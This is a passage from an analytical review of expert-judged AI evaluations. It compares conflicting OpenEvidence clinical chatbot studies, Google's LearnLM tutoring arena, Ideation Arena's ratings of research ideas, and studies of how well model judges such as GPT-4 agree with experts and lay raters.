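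OpenEvidence has been inconsistent about public tests. It criticised NYU for using MedQA, but three months later, in September 2026, it promoted its new Darwin model's perfect score on the same test, as Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*.

### What could explain the opposite results

OpenEvidence did better in the second study, and newer general models can't explain this, since stronger rivals should have made it do worse. Both studies also included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat OpenEvidence in one and lost to it in the other. OpenEvidence itself may have changed, and it has no version numbers to check. The NYU team also typed every question into it by hand, while Feng and colleagues used its API.

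The source of the questions may explain the different results, because each side won on questions from its own users. Doctors may send different questions to different tools. Rodman told Spichak that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model. If so, a sample of OpenEvidence's questions would contain mostly the kind it answers well. Palmer (2026) says in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that the NYU questions were also far shorter. That seems doubtful in general, because all twenty randomly chosen examples in the preprint are a single sentence or phrase, such as "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease".

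However, Feng and colleagues also had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence led there too, by 14.1 points on accuracy. In the NYU study it had trailed all three general models on HealthBench by at least 14 points out of 100. Neither study's HealthBench questions came from OpenEvidence's users, so the source of the questions can't fully explain why the results differ. The grading probably played a part, since NYU had three models score the HealthBench answers, while Feng and colleagues asked physicians which of two answers was better. Still, OpenEvidence's lead was smaller on HealthBench than on its own users' questions (14.1 points against 24.7), which suggests that familiar questions helped it, although the margins of error overlap.

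The criteria also favoured different tools. NYU's raters scored clarity, where OpenEvidence was reportedly weak. Feng and colleagues didn't ask about clarity but did ask about source quality and verifiability, which suit a tool that searches the literature. But they also asked about accuracy and completeness, which closely match two of NYU's criteria, and OpenEvidence led on both in their study. If OpenEvidence lost in the NYU study mainly on clarity, the two studies contradict each other less than their main findings suggest.

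The panels also differed. The NYU study had 12 raters, who each gave about 150 ratings, so a few with unusual tastes could have affected the result. Feng and colleagues matched physicians to questions, and a cardiologist reading about heart drugs may value details that a general reader finds confusing. Their panel was larger, but only 149 of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed (1.2%) completed the survey, so the raters may not be typical of those invited.

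Some raters may also have recognised OpenEvidence's style or been used to it, since about half had an account with the company. Its lead on accuracy was 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 points among the rest, so familiarity might explain some of its advantage, but not most of it.

Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead either. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, but OpenEvidence had a positive win difference both when its answer was longer (35.9 points) and when it was shorter (17.2). Claude's win difference was 7.1 points when its answer was longer and −20.9 when it was shorter. Length may explain more of GPT-5.5's last place, since its answer was the shorter one in 83% of comparisons.

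### How a sponsor can influence a result

Palmer and Spichak do not name a funder for the NYU study, but NYU had an interest in the subject because it runs its own version of GPT. Its researchers also suggested that hospitals develop their own models.

OpenEvidence's role in the other study is clearer. Palmer reports that the company approached the researchers three days after the NYU paper appeared. It supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, emailed the physicians and paid them. Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with the company. They fixed their statistical analysis in advance, and Feng ran it without knowing which system was which. They also released the questions, answers and ratings.

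These safeguards protect the analysis well, but a sponsor can influence the result before there are any data to analyse. OpenEvidence chose to commission the study, and the plan it agreed with the researchers took the main questions from its own platform. OpenEvidence had already answered these questions for its users, although the team had a model reword them slightly for the study. Even an honest analysis could therefore give a result that doesn't apply to the questions doctors ask elsewhere.

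Other companies' products have also beaten competitors on tests those companies designed. OpenAI created HealthBench, and its GPT-5.2 scored highest on it. In Wolters Kluwer's *A measured approach to evaluating AI at the point of care*, the company's UpToDate Expert AI left out less of the expected information than two general models. This could happen without cheating, because a company naturally builds its product and its tests around the same idea of a good answer.

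Companies can also be selective about independent research. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), the ARISE research network tested how often AI advice could harm patients, using real requests that doctors had sent to specialists. By July 2026, four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, had been tested. They made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models, but the differences between the four were not statistically significant. A press release from OpenEvidence (2026) instead announced that physicians had chosen it more often than all other chatbots combined. This claim referred to a separate trial in which some doctors could use any tool they liked, so their choices measured popularity.

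### A test that would decide

A decisive study would change one thing at a time. It would combine questions from NYU, OpenEvidence and a neutral source, such as ARISE's requests to specialists, and put them to the same versions of the same tools. An independent body would recruit and pay the physicians. Half of them, chosen at random, would score answers one at a time, and the other half would compare answers. Both groups would use the same criteria, which would include clarity and safety as well as source quality.

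If OpenEvidence won only on its own users' questions, the source of the questions would explain the result. The judging method would explain it if OpenEvidence won every comparison but lost when physicians scored answers separately. Such a study would need about 140 independent comparisons on each question set to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in OpenEvidence's lead between the two sets. This assumes that OpenEvidence leads by 25 points on its own questions and is level with the general models on NYU's, and that physicians call 40% of pairs equal.

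Part of this is possible already, because the preprint's answers are public. A new panel could score each one separately with NYU's published rubric. If OpenEvidence still came out ahead, the switch from scoring to comparing could not explain the disagreement. For the reverse experiment, the NYU team would have to share its 100 questions.

Testing the tools again also requires the companies' cooperation. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that the company would grant researchers API access case by case, and only if it could be "very vocal" about how they should design their tests. He would rather see studies that compare readmissions, medical errors and deaths at health systems that happened to adopt different tools. Oermann also favours comparing patients' outcomes, between doctors who have access to these models and doctors who don't.

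## Google's arena for learning, where teachers judge tutoring conversations

Clinicians on MedArena compare single answers, but tutoring has to be judged over a whole conversation. A reply that only asks the student another question may look unhelpful by itself, but it can be the right reply if it leads the student to the answer a few messages later. In May 2025, Google's LearnLM team, which adapts the company's Gemini models for education, asked teachers to compare complete conversations. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025) reports that experts preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.2% of its match-ups with rival models, excluding ties. All the models in the arena are now far behind the best available.

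### How the arena worked

In the first stage, 189 educators and teaching specialists played students, using 49 scenarios. Each scenario gave the student a goal, a personality, an opening message and a plan for the conversation. *LearnLM* (2024), the same team's report on an earlier evaluation, includes some examples. In one, a student's Python program miscounts the letters in a sentence, and the student wants a quick fix with little effort. The model has instructions, like those a school might write, to guide the student without giving away the code.

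Each educator played a student in a scenario with one model, then repeated the scenario with another, without knowing which models they were. This produced 1,333 pairs of conversations. In the second stage, 206 experts read the transcripts, with an average of 3.2 experts per pair. They rated each conversation against a rubric, then compared the two, judging for example which model tutored better and which better helped the student achieve the learning goal. The team separated the stages because playing a convincing student can conflict with judging the teaching.

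The arena paper does not say what qualifications or how much experience its raters needed. In the 2024 evaluation, all the raters had advanced degrees and at least two years' tutoring experience. Neither paper reports how often the experts agreed, although three readers per pair would have been enough to calculate it.

### Conversations that diverge

On Chatbot Arena, both models receive the same message at every turn, but in Google's arena only the opening message is the same, because the student's later messages depend on what each tutor says. One model might post the corrected Python code straight away, leaving the student nothing to do, while another might ask which characters the program counts as consonants, so that the student has to think of a reply.

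This is closer to real tutoring, but it makes the verdicts noisier because they depend partly on how the educator played the student. An educator who repeats a scenario also knows the solution the second time. The team randomised the order of the models, so this shouldn't favour any of them. An average of 6.8 educators played each scenario with each pair of models, which limits the effect of one odd performance.

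As in GDPval, the 4,306 expert assessments include multiple votes on the same work. These votes are not independent tests of the models, so the assessments provide less evidence than 4,306 assessments of separate work would.

Whole conversations also take a lot of reading. In the 2024 evaluation, LearnLM, a version of Gemini tuned for teaching, averaged 11 messages of 174 words each, or about 1,900 words per conversation. GPT-4o wrote about 1,400. An expert comparing the two had to read about 3,300 words, plus the student's messages, and remember the first conversation while reading the second. Experts rated each conversation straight after reading it, which probably helped.

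### Five principles and 25 statements

The team based its rubric on five principles from research on learning and turned each into statements about the tutor. Experts rated their agreement with each statement on a seven-point scale, or marked it as not applicable and gave a reason.

| Principle | Statements | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manages cognitive load (doesn't overwhelm the student) | 9 | Avoids irrelevant information | 82.1% |
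| Inspires active learning | 4 | Does not give away answers too quickly | 84.4% |
| Deepens metacognition (students' awareness of their own thinking) | 4 | Guides students to discover their own mistakes | 82.8% |
| Stimulates curiosity | 3 | Tries to stimulate the student's interest | 82.9% |
| Adapts to the learner | 5 | Gives explanations at the student's level | 82.0% |

Gemini scored higher than every rival on every principle. A score of 82% is about +2, or plain "agree", on the original scale from −3 to +3.

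None of the 25 statements covers whether what the tutor taught was correct. The 2024 rubric had 29 statements, including one on accuracy and one on expressing uncertainty, but the arena's version omits both. A tutor can therefore teach something incorrect and still score well on all five principles if it explains patiently, in small steps and at the right level. Some of the educators playing students did notice errors, and one complained that Gemini gave incorrect information about binary subtraction.

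### What the experts preferred

The table shows how often experts thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was the better tutor, excluding ties.

| Opponent | Gemini's win rate |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o, the version then running in the ChatGPT app | 61.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o, a version from August 2024 | 81.8% |

These four figures average 72.1%. The headline figure of 73.2% may be an average that counts some opponents more than others, or it may come from the question about learning goals.

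The paper doesn't report how many comparisons were ties. If a fifth were ties, and each counted as half a win, Gemini's win rate would be 68.6%.

Gemini apparently took part in every match-up, since four opponents, 49 scenarios and an average of 6.8 educators for each combination multiply to 1,333. If so, the other models were never compared with each other, and their ranking depends only on their results against Gemini. A Bradley-Terry model would predict that ChatGPT-4o beats GPT-4o about 74% of the time, but the arena didn't test this.

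The educators who had played the students were less impressed with Gemini, ranking it equal to ChatGPT-4o when asked which conversation had better helped them achieve their learning goal. The team's explanation is that what students find helpful often differs from good teaching. One educator said they would have loved ChatGPT-4o "as a lazy student" but thought it was a poor tutor.

Slow replies could also explain the difference. Many of the educators complained that Gemini lagged, and one reported waiting ten minutes for a response. The experts who read the transcripts did not experience these delays. The team could test this explanation by comparing the educators' votes in conversations with and without long waits.

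Long answers don't seem to have appealed to either group as they did to JudgmentBench's lawyers. Both groups often criticised tutors for overwhelming the student with text, perhaps because they imagined the reader as a struggling teenager. The rubric for the experts in the second stage also included a question about whether the length suited the student.

### What changed after December 2024

The 2024 evaluation used the same two-stage design but always compared LearnLM with another model. Experts preferred LearnLM by 31% over GPT-4o, 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was based on.

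The experts chose from seven options, from one tutor being "much better" through "about the same" to the other being "much better". The percentages apparently show the average verdict as a share of the maximum, and they are not win rates. If so, an average of 11% is a third of the way from "about the same" to "slightly better". LearnLM could have won two thirds of the comparisons if every verdict was "slightly better", or about 56% if every verdict was "much better".

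By May 2025, Google had built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the arena tested the company's main model. The arena also included newer competing models and reported win rates, which are easier to compare with results from other studies.

In 2024, too, the experts who read the conversations saw more difference between the models than the people who took part did. Educators playing students had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Claude or Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a smaller test with medical scenarios, nine physician educators consistently preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro, while the 18 medical students who had talked to the models leaned towards LearnLM but had no clear preference. A larger group of students might have shown one.

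### Google's influence on the result

Google's staff designed the arena and analysed its results, whereas OpenEvidence paid for a study of its own product but left the analysis to outside academics. Google's team did consult outside specialists on the rubric, and few teachers would object to principles such as active learning. But the experts responded to the rubric's 25 statements about each conversation before they chose the better tutor, so they probably had Google's idea of good tutoring in mind when they voted. If half of the experts had voted without seeing the rubric, the team could have measured its effect on their votes.

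Each arena scenario also included teaching instructions, which Google had trained LearnLM to follow using people's judgements of how well models did so. Experts often criticised the rival models for giving answers away. The result is useful to a school that wants a tutor to follow such instructions. It is weaker evidence about the rivals' own learning products, because the arena left out the special prompts and interfaces those products use.

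The choice of opponents helped Gemini as well. Without the older version of GPT-4o, its average win rate would fall from 72.1% to 68.8%.

Google also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise the experts' comments on all five models, though it replaced the models' names with letters. In a separate test, based on a Khan Academy benchmark for spotting students' mistakes in maths, the team used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge in place of the original, GPT-4 Turbo. Gemini came first with 87.4%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 85.8%.

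In September 2026, Google still cited the arena on its LearnLM page as evidence that Gemini 2.5 was the leading model for learning. Google has since announced that it is bringing Guided Learning, Gemini's tutoring mode, to Search and Classroom (Phillips, 2026, *Designing responsible AI for learning*). The arena compared models from early 2025, so its results are of little help to a school choosing a tutor now.

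### One overall impression or five judgements

Gemini's scores on the five principles differ by only 2.4 percentage points. It may have been about equally good at all five, or the teachers' overall impressions may have made the scores more similar (a halo effect).

Two of the statements would make a good test of whether experts judge each statement separately. One says that the tutor doesn't give away answers too quickly, and the other that it doesn't withhold information unproductively. A tutor that refuses every request for help should do well on the first and badly on the second. If experts gave such tutors similar marks on both, they were probably rating their overall impression.

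The team could also use its existing data to compare experts who read the same conversation. If an expert's score for curiosity predicts her own score for cognitive load much better than it predicts a colleague's, the extra correlation must come from the expert. She may be influenced by her overall impression or be generous with marks.

The 2024 results suggest that a halo effect does not fully explain LearnLM's lead. The lead was particularly large on active learning, metacognition and curiosity, whereas a halo effect alone should have raised scores on all five principles by about the same amount. When the educators playing students preferred LearnLM, they were also more likely to mention that it challenged them and kept them on topic, while those who preferred another model more often mentioned clarity, style or the amount of information.

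### Expert approval and student learning

The LearnLM team acknowledged in 2024 that it was unclear how well rubric scores translate into learning. Google has since run trials with real students.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, describes a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. When students in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the platform randomly gave them either a human tutor or LearnLM. Qualified teachers checked every message before it went out, and approved 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts with almost no changes.

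After help from LearnLM, students answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone. The 95% interval for this 5.5-point difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so LearnLM may have been no better. The trial tested LearnLM together with a teacher rather than alone, and it used a version based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, not the model that won the arena.

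The teachers' edits show a risk that the arena's verdicts overlook how impatient real students can get with a tutor's questions. The teachers' most common reason for changing a draft, accounting for 44.3% of edits, was to adjust the pace so that LearnLM's questions didn't exasperate the student. Some students had already found the answer and wanted to move on. The arena's experts, who were adults acting out scenarios and could only pretend to lose patience, praised Gemini for making students work things out themselves.

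*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a larger trial in Sierra Leone that did use the arena's winner, with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes. Half of the classes spent about two lessons a week using Guided Learning for eight weeks, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro and later with Gemini 3.0 Pro. On tests designed by an outside organisation, their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than those of classes with ordinary lessons (95% interval 0.027 to 0.488). Students who started with stronger maths skills gained more; by the trial's estimates, a student starting one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 standard deviations.

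The trial gives much better evidence of learning than an expert's vote, but it doesn't isolate the effect of Gemini. The classes also got tablets or computers, worked in pairs and followed a lesson structure that their teachers had prepared around the tool. Outside researchers can't easily reanalyse the results, because the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of experiments, lists the data as unavailable for public use.

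*Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning*, Google's announcement of the Sierra Leone results, also describes a study of Italian schools. Teachers there reported that 80% to 99% of the students in each class had mastered the planned skills. The teachers were judging their own lessons, which they had prepared with Gemini, and the announcement mentions no comparison group.

In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues reviewed 20 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect. AI tutors designed to guide students through their reasoning looked more promising than general chatbots, which supports the arena's criteria, but the effects on students' later work without AI were mixed. Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated the review in November 2026 to cover 52 studies, and still warned against generalising broadly to American schools.

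Access to an AI tutor can also do harm. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* reports a randomised trial with 2,379 students at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the online course system by 0.90.

Google's two trials compared its tutors with human tutors, written hints or ordinary lessons, but not with rival models. ChatGPT-4o or Claude might have produced the same gains, so the trials can't show whether the arena ranked the models correctly. To test the ranking, researchers would have to assign students at random to several of the models, then give them all the same test without AI. Experts who didn't know the results could judge the conversations. If the models they preferred also produced the largest gains, schools would have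 a good reason to trust expert votes when a full trial would take too long.

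## Ideation Arena, where researchers compare model-written research ideas

Carrying out research ideas can show whether experts judged them well, but it usually takes months. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) asked 105 computer science researchers to compare ideas from AI systems before anyone had tried them. The panel included PhD students, faculty and industry researchers, and cast over 6,000 votes.

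### What the researchers compared

Each task started from a real paper with at least ten citations. The team gave every system only the titles and abstracts of the works that paper cites, and asked for a new method based on them. Of the 24 systems, 14 were plain models and ten were research agents (five agents, each run on two models). The agents draft, criticise and revise an idea in several steps. All the models are now well behind the best available.

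The experts saw two unlabelled proposals in random order and judged them on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Which proposal... |
| --- | --- |
| Overall quality | would you rather spend time and resources developing? |
| Novelty | has the more distinctive and substantial method, beyond combining buzzwords? |
| Feasibility | has the more realistic experiments, given existing hardware and data? |
| Significance | addresses the more important problem? |
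| Specificity | gives more concrete technical detail? |

On each dimension, the experts could choose either proposal, a tie or "both bad", and the ranking counts each of the last two as half a win for each side. The experts weren't allowed to look anything up, so an unoriginal idea could win on novelty if the expert hadn't come across the earlier work.

To match ideas to raters, the team asked the experts to submit papers they had written or recently studied, and to choose their fields from a list of eight broad areas and 53 subfields. Each comparison then went to someone who had chosen the paper's topic. Of the 105 experts, 89 chose natural language processing and 49 chose robotics. The totals for the eight areas add up to 511, or nearly five areas per person. A match therefore shows that a rater had some interest in the field, but not necessarily that they worked in it. The paper doesn't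 report the raters' years of experience or how many were still students.

GPT-5.1 came first with a rating of 1,294, followed by an agent called AI-Researcher running on DeepSeek V3.2, with 1,277. DeepSeek V3.2 on its own scored 1,100. The other four agents built on it scored lower, so in these tests adding an agent usually made DeepSeek's ideas less attractive to experts.

### Two reliability figures that conflict

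Chen and colleagues report that two experts agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, counting ties as half votes, and that Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61. They don't give a formula for either figure, but their other numbers can be used as a check.

Experts who voted at random, in the same proportions as the real experts, would agree 50.57% of the time under GDPval's half-credit rule for ties. Chen and colleagues publish the same figure as their random baseline, and the table uses it to calculate agreement beyond chance.

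| Dimension | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa | Reported alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall quality | 56.8% | 50.6% | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Novelty | 54.4% | 51.3% | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Feasibility | 53.8% | 51.7% | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Significance | 56.5% | 51.9% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 55.9% | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Kappa and alpha are similar measures of agreement and should be nearly equal on data like these. Other ways of counting ties could raise the value for overall quality to almost 0.4, but not to 0.61. An alpha of 0.61 would require the experts to agree about 81% of the time. The two figures therefore can't both describe the same individual votes.

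The agreement rate also looks wrong, though by less. If every pair of ideas split the experts 68 to 32, two experts would agree about 56% of the time, and a perfect judge, which always picks the majority's favourite, would match 68% of individual votes. If some pairs were more divisive than others, a perfect judge would match even fewer votes for the same level of agreement. Yet the best model judge the team tested matched 72.6% of the experts' votes. Unless the pairs with several votes were unusually hard, two experts must have agreed at least 60% of the time.

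The number of comparisons is unclear too. Chen and colleagues say that 3,888 comparisons, on 1,675 tasks, had at least two reviewers. That would take at least 7,776 votes, but the leaderboard implies only about 6,400 in the whole study, so the 3,888 are probably votes. Some experts given the same task may have seen different pairs of ideas, which would pull the agreement rate towards 50%. Alpha may have been calculated from scores averaged over many votes, which agree better than single votes do. The team has released its data, so others can recalculate the agreement rate and alpha.

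For now, it's safest to assume that agreement was low. In small trials, average agreement was 54% with four biologists and 56% with four physicists. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 model-written ideas. The correlation between experts was 0.57, and they agreed least on whether an idea was sound. This fits Ideation Arena's low figure for feasibility.

### Why the ranking hardly moved

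Chen and colleagues also recalculated the ranking 200 times, each time using a random half of the raters. On average, the new rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.980 with the original. When they left out one field at a time, the correlation was 0.998.

A small example shows how noisy votes can produce such a stable ranking. Suppose experts prefer Model X's ideas to Model Y's in 60% of votes. Two experts judging the same pair would agree only 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. But in 600 votes, X would win about 360 times. If the team dropped half the raters, X would win about 180 of 300 votes, give or take 17, and would almost never fall below 150. Pooling the votes cancels out most of the individual error, as it did with the lawyers in JudgmentBench.

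Ideation Arena has about 540 comparisons for each system, and the systems' ratings range widely, from 1,294 down to 675. The tests were also fairly easy to pass. Each half of the panel was compared with a full ranking it had helped to produce, and the rankings from two separate halves would probably correlate at about 0.92. Leaving out a field often removed very little data. The field of multi-agent systems, for example, supplied only 2% of the source papers.

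Now suppose Y's ideas would work better, but the experts can't tell, and X wins 60% of votes only because it writes longer proposals. The numbers in the example stay the same. Dropping raters can't reveal the mistake, because those who remain also prefer long proposals.

When two systems in Ideation Arena had similar ratings, experts preferred the longer proposal on overall quality 55.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that adjusting the ranking for length changed it much more than removing people from the data did. The last column converts each correlation into a typical change of rank among the 24 systems.

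| Change to the analysis | Correlation with original ranking | Typical change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave out one field | 0.998 | 0.4 places |
| Drop half the raters | 0.980 | 1.4 places |
| Adjust overall quality for length | 0.836 | 4 places |

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the right one, because many of the lowest-ranked systems wrote something like an abstract instead of a full proposal, and experts had good reason to mark them down for it. But the choice of how to treat length clearly affects the result more than the choice of raters does.

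The systems' ratings on the five dimensions all correlate above 0.95, so the dimensions don't provide five separate checks. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends keeping novelty and feasibility distinct. But asking about them separately may not be enough to prevent a halo effect.

A high correlation is also weak evidence that first place is stable. Swapping the top two of 24 systems lowers the correlation only to 0.999. GPT-5.1 leads AI-Researcher by 17 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 52%. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the most influential votes instead of dropping votes at random, in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. On Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes changed the leader. MT-bench, a test with expert raters and carefully written questions, was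 notably more robust.

### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

Chen and colleagues could use the hidden papers as an outside check on the experts' judgements, since each paper contains an idea that its authors had carried out. Systems whose proposals were closer to the real paper did not rank higher. But the similarity software gave almost the same score to any two proposals on the same topic (0.933) as to a proposal and the real paper (0.935), so the comparison shows little about whether the experts chose well.

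In a more direct test, Si, Yang and Hashimoto at Stanford collected 49 ideas from NLP researchers and 49 from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all about ways of prompting language models (*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 2024). After a model rewrote every proposal in the same style, experts in a small test could not tell which ones came from people.

All 79 reviewers had published at least two papers, and 72 had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the model's ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the researchers' ideas 4.84. Their overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but only weakly with those for feasibility (0.10).

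The researchers' ideas were not especially strong competition for the model's, because most researchers had thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they placed it in only the top 43% of their own ideas. The model's proposals were also about a third longer.

Reviewers in Si and colleagues' study agreed 56.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues call their own agreement figures comparable, but the two studies measured different things. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups, used one group to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other group agreed. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at the AI conferences NeurIPS and ICLR agreed 66.0% and 71.9% of the time. Experts apparently find it harder to agree about an idea than about a paper with results.

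In the second stage, reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the human ones. The team assigned ideas at random within each researcher's chosen topics, without saying whether the model or a person had written them. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. A new panel of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

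| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas ended up behind on each, but with only 43 projects the final differences could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the model's early lead disappeared, but not that the human ideas were better. Early scores were also mostly poor predictors of later scores for individual ideas. Among the model's ideas, those rated most exciting at first even tended to be rated less exciting than the others later.

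The reviewers' comments help to explain the fall. Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Afterwards, reviewers could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run or lacked a proper comparison.

Changes to the plans explain little. Six of the model's ideas called for large studies with human raters, and researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving those six out did not alter the conclusions. Luck may explain more, because some of the early scores were probably too high by chance. Among the ideas that researchers carried out, the model's early lead in overall score was 0.8 points, compared with 0.1 in the original study, or 0.6 for model ideas that an author had selected by hand. Researchers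 also spent less time on the model's ideas than on the human ones (94 hours against 113), although reviewers rated the code equally good.

### Predicting which idea will work

The scores given after the experiments are still opinions. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used a more objective test. They took pairs of methods from published papers, removed the results and asked which method had done better on most of the benchmarks. Twenty-five NLP researchers judged 45 pairs, with five researchers judging each pair.

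The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about what guessing would achieve. The team had picked a challenging set, and with so few pairs the true rate could be as high as 63%, so the experts may have had some skill. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on past results got 29 right, so the task wasn't impossible.

Individual experts matched their group's majority 75.1% of the time, a rate that Wen and colleagues compare to agreement among conference reviewers. Each expert's own vote counts towards that majority, so even five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time. The experts therefore agreed only a little more than they would have by chance.

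Ideation Arena's votes might do better, since some of its proposals were much weaker than others. Researchers could test this by carrying out both ideas in a sample of pairs and counting how often the experts' choice worked better. If that happened 60% of the time, they would need about 200 pairs for an 80% chance of distinguishing the result from a coin toss. At 103 hours per idea, those 400 ideas would take about 41,000 hours.

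Automation could make such a test practical. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that writes the code for an idea and runs the experiment. It implemented a large fraction of the ideas that leading models proposed for two problems in training language models. This approach suits questions that a benchmark score can settle, such as whether a method works, but experts would still have to judge whether the problem was worth solving.

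## How model judges compare with experts and lay people

GDPval valued one expert comparison at about $86, which gives developers a strong reason to use model judges instead. Some of the studies described so far tested a model judge against their own panel, with mixed results. After allowing for chance agreement, GDPval's judge agreed with experts about three quarters as often as a second expert would, and JudgmentBench's judges picked the intended answer in 60% to 89% of comparisons. Other studies focused on model judges, and a few of these also recruited lay raters, which helps to show whether a model judge reproduces the judgement of experts or of lay people.

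### MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made the early case for model judges. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including creative writing and maths. The paper describes its 58 raters as experts, but most were graduate students, and some questions, such as one asking for a travel blog post about Hawaii, require little expertise.

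Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the raters 85% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and the team counted a tie whenever the two verdicts differed. Excluding ties therefore removed the pairs on which GPT-4's verdicts were inconsistent.

Zheng and colleagues also found weaknesses that later studies have found again. When two answers were nearly the same, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after their order was swapped only 65% of the time. It also accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, including on some questions it could solve when asked directly. Giving it a reference answer cut this to 3 of 20.

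### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (October 2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with those of ten registered dietitians, who had 2 to 30 years of experience (9.6 on average), and ten clinical psychologists, who had 6 to 38 years (15.2 on average). Each expert read 25 questions from their field, each with one answer by GPT-4o and one by GPT-3.5-turbo, and said which answer was better overall. They also answered two narrower questions about each pair, such as which answer was more accurate.

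GPT-4 judged the same pairs, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to act as an expert dietitian or psychologist. The table shows how often it agreed with the experts.

| Question | Dietitians | Dietitians, expert persona | Psychologists | Psychologists, expert persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better overall | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
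| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

The dietitians agreed with each other on the better answer 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%. If chance agreement is 50%, GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians a little over half as far above chance as they agreed with each other (14 points against 25). For the psychologists, it was a little under half (10 against 22).

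The abstract gives only the higher figures, 68% and 64%, from the tests with the expert persona. It is doubtful that the persona helped. All the overall figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests that the team compared GPT-4 with each panel's combined verdict on 25 questions. If so, the persona changed the result on one question in each field. Each figure for a single criterion rests on only about ten verdicts, so the fall from 70% to 40% for clarity amounts to roughly three.

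The team also recruited ten lay raters for each field through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields, or 76% with the expert persona. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that models learn lay preferences because developers train them mostly on lay people's feedback. They report a highly significant difference between lay raters and experts. Counted by question, however, GPT-4 matched the lay raters on 20 of 25 and the experts on 16 or 15, and gaps of that size could easily be due to chance.

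The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. The experts looked for mistakes and risks. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it offered a likely diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. A dietitian objected that an answer to someone with diabetes did not stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet. GPT-4 missed problems like these, and its explanations often just repeated details from the question or the answers.

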